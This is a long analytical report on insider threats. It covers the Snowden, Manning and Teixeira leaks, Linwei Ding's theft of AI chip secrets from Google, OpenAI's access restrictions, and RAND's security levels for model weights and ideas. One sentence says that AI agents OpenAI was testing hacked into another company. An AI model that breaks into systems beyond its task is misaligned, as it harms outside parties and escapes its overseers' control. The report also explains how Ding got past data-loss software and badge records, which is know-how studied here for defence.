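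Different people held several warnings about Snowden. The CIA, where he had worked until 2009, made an entry about him in the database that agencies use to check each other's clearances. The NSA had looked him up about three weeks earlier and was not alerted to the new entry. In 2010 the CIA relied on the database when it refused him access to its information, but the NSA later gave him a post in Hawaii. The committee said it was unclear whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known about the entry.

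A routine check of Snowden's background in 2011 was no better. The contractor responsible never verified his time at the CIA or spoke to his supervisors there. The only character references it used were his mother and his girlfriend, both of whom he had named himself. The government's counterintelligence office later called the check incomplete.

In 2012 a fellow administrator came close to finding Snowden out after noticing that Snowden's personal drive held far more data than most. The administrator asked why, Snowden described a task that fitted his duties, and the matter seems to have ended there. To get further, the administrator would have needed someone else to check whether the task existed.

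Another chance to question Snowden's behavior came in 2013. After he changed jobs, he kept returning after hours to his old desk, in a building 20 minutes' drive away. The committee found he had no work reason to go there. Badge records alone would have shown an employee entering a building he was allowed to enter, but someone who compared them with his new job might have asked why he was there.

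The warnings about Teixeira were much more direct, but he kept his access throughout. CBS News reported that members of his unit failed to act properly after at least four security incidents. In September 2022 a colleague saw him taking notes on classified intelligence and putting the paper in his pocket. The next month, after he asked very specific questions at a briefing, his supervisors told him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 another colleague saw him reading material unrelated to his job.

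The Inspector General found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was leaking information. But some members of the unit knew about several of the incidents and deliberately withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. The Inspector General thought a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months. It would not have prevented the leak, because Teixeira had been posting for more than half a year before the first written warning.

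The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. It relieved the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that other organisations were still doing the group's work eight months after the arrest. Punishment on this scale gives other units a reason to report, but it does less to ease the fear that kept Teixeira's colleagues quiet, that a report would do him more harm than he deserved. Colleagues may speak up more readily if the usual first response is a temporary limit on access and a private check.

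### Who found them out

| Leaker | Leak began | Discovery | Time between | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | January 2010 | Late May 2010 | Under five months | A man she had confided in online told the authorities |
| Snowden | 12 July 2012 | 5 June 2013 | Almost 11 months | His employer reported him missing on the day of the first newspaper story |
| Teixeira | Early 2022 | April 2023 | About 15 months | The documents spread beyond his Discord group and reporters found them |

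Monitoring did not expose Manning, Snowden or Teixeira. Even after Snowden's leave ended on Friday 31 May, his employer did not start looking for him until Monday 3 June, and it reported him to the NSA two days later.

All three also gave the documents to people who might publish them or pass them on. Someone stealing for a foreign government or a rival company would try to keep the theft secret. These leaks could have gone on for much longer if no confidant or news story had exposed them, so such a thief would probably go undetected for longer than the times in the table.

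### How far to trust the Snowden review

Committee members from both parties adopted the review unanimously. It calls Snowden a serial exaggerator and a disgruntled employee, and rejects his claim to be a whistleblower. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that he and other critics vehemently denied these conclusions. A commentary in Common Dreams (2016), published while the full text was still secret, called the committee's public summary "aggressively dishonest".

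The critics are right to question the committee's method. The committee did not interview Snowden or the co-workers who might be witnesses, to avoid disturbing a future trial. Its staff relied instead on intelligence officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers. The summary also overstates the evidence in one place. It states that Snowden never obtained a high-school equivalency diploma, but according to a footnote in the full review, an associate of his claims to have seen official records showing that he did.

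Snowden's motive is harder to establish. He said his breaking point came in March 2013, when the Director of National Intelligence testified to Congress. The committee replied that the downloads had begun eight months earlier, a few weeks after a manager reprimanded him for an angry email. These dates count against his account, but they do not show that the reprimand prompted the downloads. One former co-worker remembered him saying, before he moved to Hawaii, that government surveillance had gone too far. Another remembered him having no doubt that the NSA's work was legal. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that one of the programmes he revealed, the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, went beyond what the law allowed.

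The figure of 1.5 million documents is the agencies' assessment of what Snowden removed, and the committee called it an estimate when it released the declassified text. It does not measure how much he gave away. By August 2016 the press had published or cited fewer than 1,500 of the documents, less than 0.1 per cent. Snowden says he never shared the whole collection with anyone. The committee pointed to a Russian legislator who said Snowden had shared intelligence with Moscow, and much of its evidence on this remains secret.

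These disputes have less bearing on the security failures. The account of how Snowden gathered the files comes mostly from the NSA's technical reconstruction and does not depend on his motives. The agency also had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

### Executive Order 13587 and what came after

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, in response to Manning's leak. It covered both the security of classified networks and the "responsible sharing" of the information on them, since the White House did not want agencies to go back to withholding intelligence from each other. The order required agencies with classified networks to set up insider threat programmes to deter, detect and limit leaks. In November 2012 the White House added a national insider threat policy with minimum standards, which required agencies to monitor and audit what people did on classified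 networks. After Snowden's disclosures, a February 2014 memorandum called for corrective measures on classified networks, including steps to reduce the risk from administrators and other privileged users.

*Insider Threat Overlays*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists technical controls for carrying out these policies. The 2018 edition includes monitoring accounts for unusual use, disabling high-risk people's accounts and analysing privileged users' commands. It also includes comparing network logs with physical access records and information from non-technical sources. An analyst who did this for Snowden could have compared his evening visits with his new job description and his network activity.

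Agencies were slow to carry out these measures. Snowden's first mass download came nine months after the executive order, and the minimum standards did not exist until four months after that. His case is a poor test of whether the measures work, because many were not yet in place. Congress later set a deadline of October 2014, three years after the order, for full implementation on the top-secret networks of seven agencies.

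The NSA drew up its own list of security fixes, called "Secure the Net". It included two-person control over transfers to removable media, fewer privileged users and continuous checks on staff in place of occasional reinvestigations. More than a year after the first disclosures, the agency had not finished many of them, including some of the simpler ones, despite having money to spend and Congress watching. Four were still outstanding in August 2016. That month the Defense Department's Inspector General found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorised to transfer data. It also had not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users or consistently secured its server racks.

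### What Teixeira's leak says about the reforms

Teixeira began posting more than ten years after the executive order, so delay in carrying out the reforms is a much weaker excuse in his case. He carried out paper, the route the reforms did least to block. Two-person control over removable media and alarms for bulk downloads responded to the methods of Manning and Snowden. The government also had not solved the problem of access, since a junior technician could still open reports from several agencies on subjects unrelated to his work.

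Monitoring had improved, but mainly as a source of evidence after the fact. According to the FBI's affidavit, one agency had a record of Teixeira searching classified reporting for the word "leak" on 6 April 2023, the day the story became public. The records helped investigators confirm whom to arrest, but they had not led anyone to question why he had spent more than a year reading material outside his job.

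The reforms also relied on staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. Teixeira's colleagues saw what he was doing and wrote some of it down. But the unit dealt with the problem itself by telling him to stop, and nobody who could remove his access received the full story. More training in spotting insiders would not have made much difference.

Teixeira's leak alone cannot show that the reforms failed overall. Well over a million people hold top-secret clearances, and there is no public count of those the new controls stopped or discouraged from leaking. But the case does show that a formal insider threat programme cannot be relied on to make up for a unit that lets people look into classified material they do not need for their work and does not monitor its printers.

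After a review in 2023, the Pentagon ordered tighter control of top-secret documents, a new office for insider threats and plans for equipment to detect electronic devices in secure rooms. Of these, tighter document control most directly addresses Teixeira's method. He took the documents home first, so a device detector in a secure room would not have caught him taking the photographs.

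## Google: the theft of AI trade secrets by Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer resembled the leaks from classified networks. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over almost a year. He had permission to read the files, and Google discovered the copying only after a warning from someone outside the company.

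The trade secrets concerned chips, data centres and software, not model weights. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories, which cover the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that house those chips and the ones Google buys, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A rival with these files would still have to build the machines and train a model.

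### Two companies in China

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps chips run AI workloads efficiently. Google's need-to-know rule limited access to the files he later took, but he was allowed to see them because they related to his work.

According to The Wire China, which covered the trial, a recruiter was introducing Ding to Chinese technology companies by 2021. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of one of them, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he uploaded his first 129 files. In June Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China, where he helped the company look for investors.

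The uploads ended on 2 May 2023. By the end of that month Ding was running his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. In November he pitched it in Beijing at an investor event held by MiraclePlus, a programme that funds start-ups. A Zhisuan document from the same week contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. Ding did not tell Google about either company.

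Ding's lawyers argued that he had always taken copious notes and that the files were more of these notes. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone, and an expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents at issue. The jury still found that he had stolen trade secrets, but it is unclear how much the theft helped anyone.

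### A closed case and an outside tip

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be at the office. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all his copies of Google's confidential information, and Fuller closed the case.

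That day, Fuller could also have checked Google's logs, which recorded Ding's earlier uploads, and a profile of Ding and his company that MiraclePlus had published about two weeks before. Instead, he relied on what Ding told him. Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*.

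Ding resigned on 26 December. Two or three days later somebody told Google about the pitch in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within an hour, searched his history and found the earlier uploads. The next morning he got onto the campus with a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. A company that suspects an employee of theft should cut off access to the account, the laptop and the building at the same time.

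Google's own monitoring caught only the last 66 files, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft. The main theft went undiscovered for more than 19 months after the first upload, longer than any of the three leakers from classified networks went before being caught. Like them, Ding gave himself away, in his case by advertising his Google experience on a stage.

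### What each control missed

Google had most of the controls a security consultant would ask for. Prosecutors listed them in the indictment to show that the company had taken reasonable care of its secrets, so the list may make Google's security look better than it was.

| Control | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users and devices | Keep out strangers and unknown machines | Ding used his own account and his Google laptop |
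| Restricted documents | Limit sensitive files to staff who need them | His job gave him access |
| Data loss prevention | Monitor and log transfers out of the network | He removed the labels that the software looked for |
| Activity logs | Record uploads and other actions | They held the evidence, but nobody found it until the tip |
| Network limits for staff in China | Reduce what a traveller can reach | He still uploaded 66 files from there |
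| Badge readers and entrance cameras | Show who is in the building | A colleague scanned his badge, and nobody checked the footage for weeks |
| Contracts and training | Forbid outside work that conflicts with Google's business | He signed, then hid both companies |

Ding got past the data loss software by pasting text and screenshots from Google's documents into the Notes application on his laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the pasting removed details such as the author and the original folder, which the software used to recognise sensitive material.

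Google's other difficulty was volume, because its software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded about six million events a day. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. If each document made one event, Ding's uploads were about one in every 1.7 million events over the period of his uploads. An alarm that wrongly flagged one event in 10,000 would go off about 600 times a day.

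This explains why nobody found the uploads by browsing the logs, but it is a weaker excuse for having no alarm that caught them. Ding sent 129 files to a personal account on a single day. A limit on the number of files going to personal accounts would have caught that, even if the software could not recognise any of the documents. Some honest employees would also have hit the limit, but a manager could have asked them why.

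### The borrowed badge

Prosecutors said in the indictment that another employee scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, while he was in China. Google's investigators saw the scans on footage from the building's entrance, and the employee, who was Ding's intern, told them that he had asked for the scans to make it look as though he was at work. She testified at the trial that he had not told her about raising money for a start-up, and that colleagues often scanned badges for each other after Google began requiring staff to return to the office.

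The false scans hid Ding's absence during the weeks when he was preparing to leave. He had finished the uploads in the main theft seven months earlier, so the scans did not help conceal it.

A badge log shows that a card was used but not who used it. The log indicated that Ding was in California when he was in China, and a borrowed badge could also make an innocent employee appear to have been at the scene of a theft. Such records are especially weak where staff have an ordinary reason to lend their badges, such as an attendance rule. Using the log to accuse or clear someone requires other evidence of who held the card, such as camera footage or a fingerprint scan.

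The scans should have made Ding easier to catch. Google had an alert called the "Impossible Location Signal", which compared where an employee's badge was with where their account was logging in. It was built to find mismatches such as a badge in California and a laptop in China. Without the scans, Ding would only have appeared absent. The Wire China reported that Google failed to flag the discrepancy. If lending badges was as common as the intern said, security staff may have learned to expect such mismatches. But Fuller had good reason to compare the two records himself, because he interviewed Ding on one of the three days and suspected that Ding was not in the office.

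### Which lessons apply to weights

Model weights are harder to move than small documents. Even at a megabyte a page, Ding's 14,000 pages come to 14 gigabytes, less than one per cent of a two-terabyte model. At his average pace, copying the whole model would have taken about 135 years, and he could not have pasted it into a notes application. A company can also keep weights behind an interface, which Google could not easily have done with its chip designs because engineers have to read design documents to use them.

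The time before detection matters for model weights too, because a thief who has 19 months needs to move only about 3.4 gigabytes a day, roughly the size of a film, to take two terabytes. Large files are harder to steal only if somebody adds up what each person has sent out over months, as the plant that employed Leonid Smirnov needed to do with its uranium. The failed interview is also relevant, since a signed promise to delete files is no more reliable when the files are model weights.

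### Conviction, partial acquittal and sentence

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He objected mostly to the timing of the evidence. Prosecutors had dated the theft to between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023 and later. Ding downloaded the files again in December 2023, when the evidence of intent was stronger, but Chhabria said prosecutors had not presented that download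 to the jury as a theft. The ruling therefore leaves Ding as a thief who was working for himself, which is closest to the volunteer among the four kinds of insider.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts it at $25,000. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

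### How much prosecution deters

Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, partly to deter others in Silicon Valley, according to Soha's Vietnamese-language report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months. Ding's lawyers had sought a sentence in that range, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Google still had every file he copied, so a loss was hard to show. Chhabria thought the range too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". A court might put a much higher value on stolen weights because the cost of training them is known, but no case has tested this.

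Other engineers have received longer terms for stealing trade secrets. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for taking missile-detection technology (US Department of Justice, *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*). Hao Zhang got 18 months despite a conviction for economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*).

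Ding faced penalties besides prison. His lawyers said that he had lost his career, that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. But he had stood to gain a good deal. MiraclePlus normally pays $300,000 for seven per cent of a company, which would have valued Zhisuan at about $4.3 million on paper.

In the deterrence model described earlier, the thief's estimate of his chance of capture matters as much as the penalty. Ding had uploaded files for almost a year without consequences, so he had reason to think that chance was low. He did worry about punishment, and wrote in one message from China that he wouldn't dare go back to the United States for some time. The fear seems to have affected where he planned to live more than what he was willing to do. He did go back that December, but with a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home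 on 6 January. If the tip had reached Google ten days later, he could have been beyond the reach of an American court.

In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. Sanctions can affect some people whom prosecutors cannot reach. They can do little further harm to Zhisuan, which is defunct, but they may make other investors more careful about founders who advertise a former employer's technology.

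When the alleged thief moves to a rival in the same country, a civil suit can bring results sooner than a prosecution. Elon Musk's xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI, and that he admitted taking files when the company confronted him in August. If that account is right, xAI found the copying within weeks, while Google took 19 months to find Ding's. In September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order limited how he could use anything he had taken, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

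## OpenAI: restricting what staff can see

Linwei Ding could read Google's chip designs because his job required it, but staff at OpenAI could also read about sensitive projects unrelated to their jobs. The company has since restricted some of this access, but people familiar with its practices say it was slow to do so.

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract employees and to encourage the creativity that leads to breakthroughs, according to a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express in November 2026. The field grew out of universities, where scientists discuss their research openly.

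### The 2023 intrusion

In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the hacker took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only channels that were open to the whole company. If both accounts are right, details of GPT-4 were in channels that every employee could read, so an intruder needed only one employee's access to see them.

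Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the intrusion, he shared the memo with some board members. Five people told Reuters that staff had already raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

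### Tents and blocked connections

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal rules, speeding up the effort after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January. One change was "information tenting", which limits a sensitive project to a list of approved staff. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in a shared office. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI checked fingerprints at some doors and kept some of its technology on offline systems.

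OpenAI also began to block outgoing internet connections unless someone had approved them. Many companies block only the destinations they know to be dangerous, so the security team has to think of every place a thief might send a file. Under OpenAI's rule, an employee could upload documents to a personal account, as Ding did, only if someone had already approved that destination.

Under this rule, a thief can still send stolen data through an approved website if they have a personal account there. The rule also doesn't stop someone from photographing a screen or revealing secrets in conversation. Tents help with these last two risks by limiting who knows each secret.

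### The shared code repository

Much of OpenAI's code stayed outside the tents. The five people told Reuters that the company kept most of it in a single repository, or monorepo. A shared repository makes it easy to reuse a colleague's work, but anyone at OpenAI who could open the code could also see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code.

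OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. This largely addresses the concern that an ordinary engineer could copy a finished model. It is less reassuring about the theft of techniques, because OpenAI did not say that all of its most sensitive work is kept separately, and ordinary code can reveal a good deal about how a company trains its models.

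The critics are anonymous, and any who left the company unhappy may remember mostly its faults. The Indian Express also gives no example of a foreign government using the repository. But a break-in in July 2026 supports part of the critics' account. The security company Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into some internal systems, including the monorepo. An outsider who takes over an employee's account gains more when employees can read more. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

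Chat systems create the same risk at other companies. In October 2026 another security start-up, Cathedral Systems, said it had gained access to Slack channels where Anthropic's staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

One source told Reuters that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. That summer, AI agents OpenAI was testing had hacked into another company, which brought scrutiny from government officials. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. The company says it now reviews them regularly.

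### Why a confusing archive protects less than it did

The monorepo's size and complexity may have deterred some would-be thieves, because someone who could open every file still had to find the few that mattered. AI agents can now do that searching.

Suppose an archive holds 100,000 documents, and 20 of them explain a valuable training technique. An employee who doesn't know where to look and spends a minute on each document would need almost 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, to check them all. Keyword search helps only if they know the right words, and teams often use code names. With an AI search tool, they can describe what they want in plain language and get perhaps 40 likely documents, which take less than an hour to check.

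The search also becomes harder to notice, because opening 40 files looks like ordinary work, while an employee who opens tens of thousands of unrelated files may set off an alarm.

In this example the tool shows people only what they already had permission to read. The problem is the permissions, which were always too wide but did little harm while the archive was hard to search. A tool can also have wider access than the employee using it. If it can read every compartment and summarises what it finds, it may reveal material that the employee could not open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security practitioners at frontier AI companies are increasingly concerned about this.

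A company can reduce the risk by making the tool check each user's permissions before it retrieves anything. That does not work if the company has trained a model on the documents, because the model may repeat what it learned to anyone who asks. RAND therefore recommends controlling the use of sensitive techniques as training data, starting at the second of its five security levels.

A spy who uses AI search has to type what he is looking for, which gives defenders one advantage. Such queries are now part of a criminal case.

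### The recording device in the conference room

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on 9 October 2026. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

The device was installed around 28 September, according to the complaint as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI staff found it two days later in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. According to the complaint, Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room on several dates.

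The conference room had no camera when the device was installed, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI then added one, and the FBI says the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. The complaint alleges that he used a productivity tool to ask about the company's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. According to a court filing described by Reuters, he used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly looked for the officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

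These facts about rooms and calendars are not normally secret, and staff need them to book meetings. But someone could combine them to work out where to put a recorder and when to switch it on. A company that restricts access one document at a time can miss this risk, because an AI tool can combine many harmless documents into a useful answer.

Prosecutors made further allegations in an 18 October memorandum arguing that Alfozan should stay in jail. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports their claims that he encrypted the recordings and altered the device so that no data passed between it and the television. They also said that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed to go once his OpenAI shares had vested. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October.

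Alfozan's lawyers offered innocent explanations for some of this. They argued that immigration rules required his wife to leave the country by that date and that he was about to start parental leave, according to Metz and Mekelburg in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. They said the electronic devices found in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

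In October senior officials described the case against Alfozan as a matter of national security, but in November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that on 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan must pay half of the $1 million bond, with three friends guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

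At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings. Having trade secrets on a computer does not prove theft, since engineers handle them for their work. The number of recordings is also a poor guide to how many meetings he might have captured, because prosecutors say he had researched voice-activated recording, which could split one meeting into many files.

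OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Even so, an executive meeting room is a valuable target because someone listening there can learn about several projects at once. A tent can stop an engineer on one project from learning about another, but executives have to discuss all of them to decide which ones get more staff and computing power. Their meeting room therefore needs at least as much protection as the most tightly restricted project they discuss there. Someone planted the recorder in a room that had a rule about who could attend meetings but no camera to show who went in.

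### Why ideas are harder to zone than weights

A recorder in a meeting room could never capture a model's weights, but it could capture the idea behind the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the RAND study from July 2026, deals with this second kind of asset. It lists 44 ways to steal techniques and design knowledge, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. The other six are new, mostly because people can communicate an idea or observe it:

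- getting someone to reveal it in conversation
- learning it from a former employee
- reading it over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside the building
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks it.

Training techniques are harder to protect than weights, in large part because describing them takes so little data. A connection that would need six months to send two terabytes of weights could send a three-kilobyte description of a technique in about a fortieth of a second, so no practical limit on outgoing data would stop it. A thief also needs only one version of an idea, whether it comes from the code, a document or someone's memory. Departing employees will still remember how the model works after the company closes their accounts.

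A stolen idea can stay useful for longer than a stolen model. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model by training it on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before it was published would not have had a model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. RAND also cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of progress could reach the same performance with about an eighth of the computing power. The rival would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, so stolen ideas are worth far more to a large AI company than to a criminal gang.

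Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels (ISLs), which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each ISL includes the measures from the ISLs below it and from the matching RAND level. Compartments, which separate groups of staff and the information they share, become stricter at each level.

| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Examples of other measures |
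|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal division | Software that detects attacks on important computers |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Named compartments have their own access lists, which the login system enforces | No removable storage, and controls on screen captures |
| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments, and the operating system keeps out even administrators from other compartments | Remote work only from approved places, and strict rules on foreign travel |
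| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments | No remote work on protected ideas, and living quarters on site |

On the evidence above, OpenAI has restricted access unevenly. Its tents and separate repositories resemble the compartments at ISL3, but a monorepo open to anyone with access to the code falls short of the need-to-know sharing at ISL2. RAND allows a company to protect its weights more strongly than its ideas if the company thinks attackers are more likely to want the weights. OpenAI's reply to Reuters suggests that the company made a choice of this kind, though it did not say so.

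### What compartments cost

Compartments reduce what each employee can give away, though they do not make employees more trustworthy. In the earlier example, 50 readers, each with a one in a thousand chance of betrayal, produced a leak about 5 per cent of the time. With 400 researchers who can all read everything, the figure is about 33 per cent. Splitting them into eight groups of 50, and keeping each idea within one group, brings the risk for any given idea back to about 5 per cent.

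Separating staff into groups stops them from sharing ideas across groups. The 400 researchers form 79,800 possible pairs, of which only 9,800, or about 12 per cent, are in the same group. The loss of useful conversation is smaller than the share of separated pairs, because most people mainly talk to colleagues on their own project. If nine in ten useful conversations already happen within a group, the split prevents only one in ten.

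Supporters of openness can reply that this tenth may contain the best ideas. Researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas, which is why the RAND team considers the ISL5 ban on working in several compartments particularly difficult for AI research. A team that can't see another's failed experiments may spend a month repeating them. Restricting access also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice an error or a dangerous result.

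Staff who want tighter rules argue that openness also helps foreign governments. The five people told Reuters that some OpenAI employees grow more worried as AI becomes more capable, because open discussion then becomes more useful to spies. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition for the lack of action, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI disputes the charge and says it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states.

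The experts RAND consulted were also divided, though they agreed on more than the public argument suggests. Both those who wanted strict measures and those who stressed the drawbacks generally accepted that the threat was real and the drawbacks were serious. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the drawbacks in a particular organisation. Only one of the 20 workshop participants was listed as having expertise in AI research, compared with four each in security engineering and security leadership, so the group had little direct experience of the work that compartments would slow down.

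Neither side has measured how many discoveries or thefts compartments prevent. The case for compartments is strongest where people have access they hardly use, such as an engineer's ability to read a sensitive project unrelated to their work. Removing that access disrupts research little and reduces what a thief with an AI search tool can find. Separating researchers who already exchange ideas every day is much more disruptive, and it makes sense only for techniques that a well-equipped rival could use and would not soon discover independently.

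## RAND's Security Level 3: controls against insiders within a year

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND designed them so that a company could add them gradually over six to 12 months, which at the faster pace means about ten new controls a week.

RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. Many security teams and auditors already know it, so a company can often build on work it has done for other purposes. The 262 controls address 31 ways of stealing weights that RAND rates as highly feasible.

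RAND's 2024 study explains the main measures and the reasons for them in its benchmark for SL3, the third of its five levels. The 2026 controls may differ from that benchmark in detail.

### How likely a bribe is to work

For the 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's experts scored how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker. Scores run from 1, a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, to 5, a chance of more than 80 per cent, in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives the scores for three ways of recruiting or placing an insider.

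| Method | Amateurs and professional opportunists (OC1 and OC2) | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operations (OC4) | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 (up to 20%) | 4 (60–80%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Extortion | 1 (up to 20%) | 4 (60–80%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Candidate placement | 1 (up to 20%) | 1 (up to 20%) | 3 (40–60%) | 5 (over 80%) |

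The experts thought a capable criminal group was about as likely as a routine state operation to succeed in bribing or threatening an employee. A bribe can look harmless to the employee who takes it. In one of RAND's examples, an attacker pays an employee to try out a new product. An extortionist can create leverage by persuading someone to copy one unimportant file and then threatening to report them. Placing a candidate takes more preparation because the attacker has to train someone and get them hired.

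To produce the scores, RAND asked experts for their own estimates, then showed them tentative scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. The final scores roughly represent the middle of expert opinion rather than a calculated average. RAND discarded an opinion only when known cases contradicted it.

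The scores describe one operation against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if he needs other methods to steal them. So the 60 to 80 per cent for bribery is not the chance of losing a model. RAND did not estimate how far the SL3 controls would reduce that figure.

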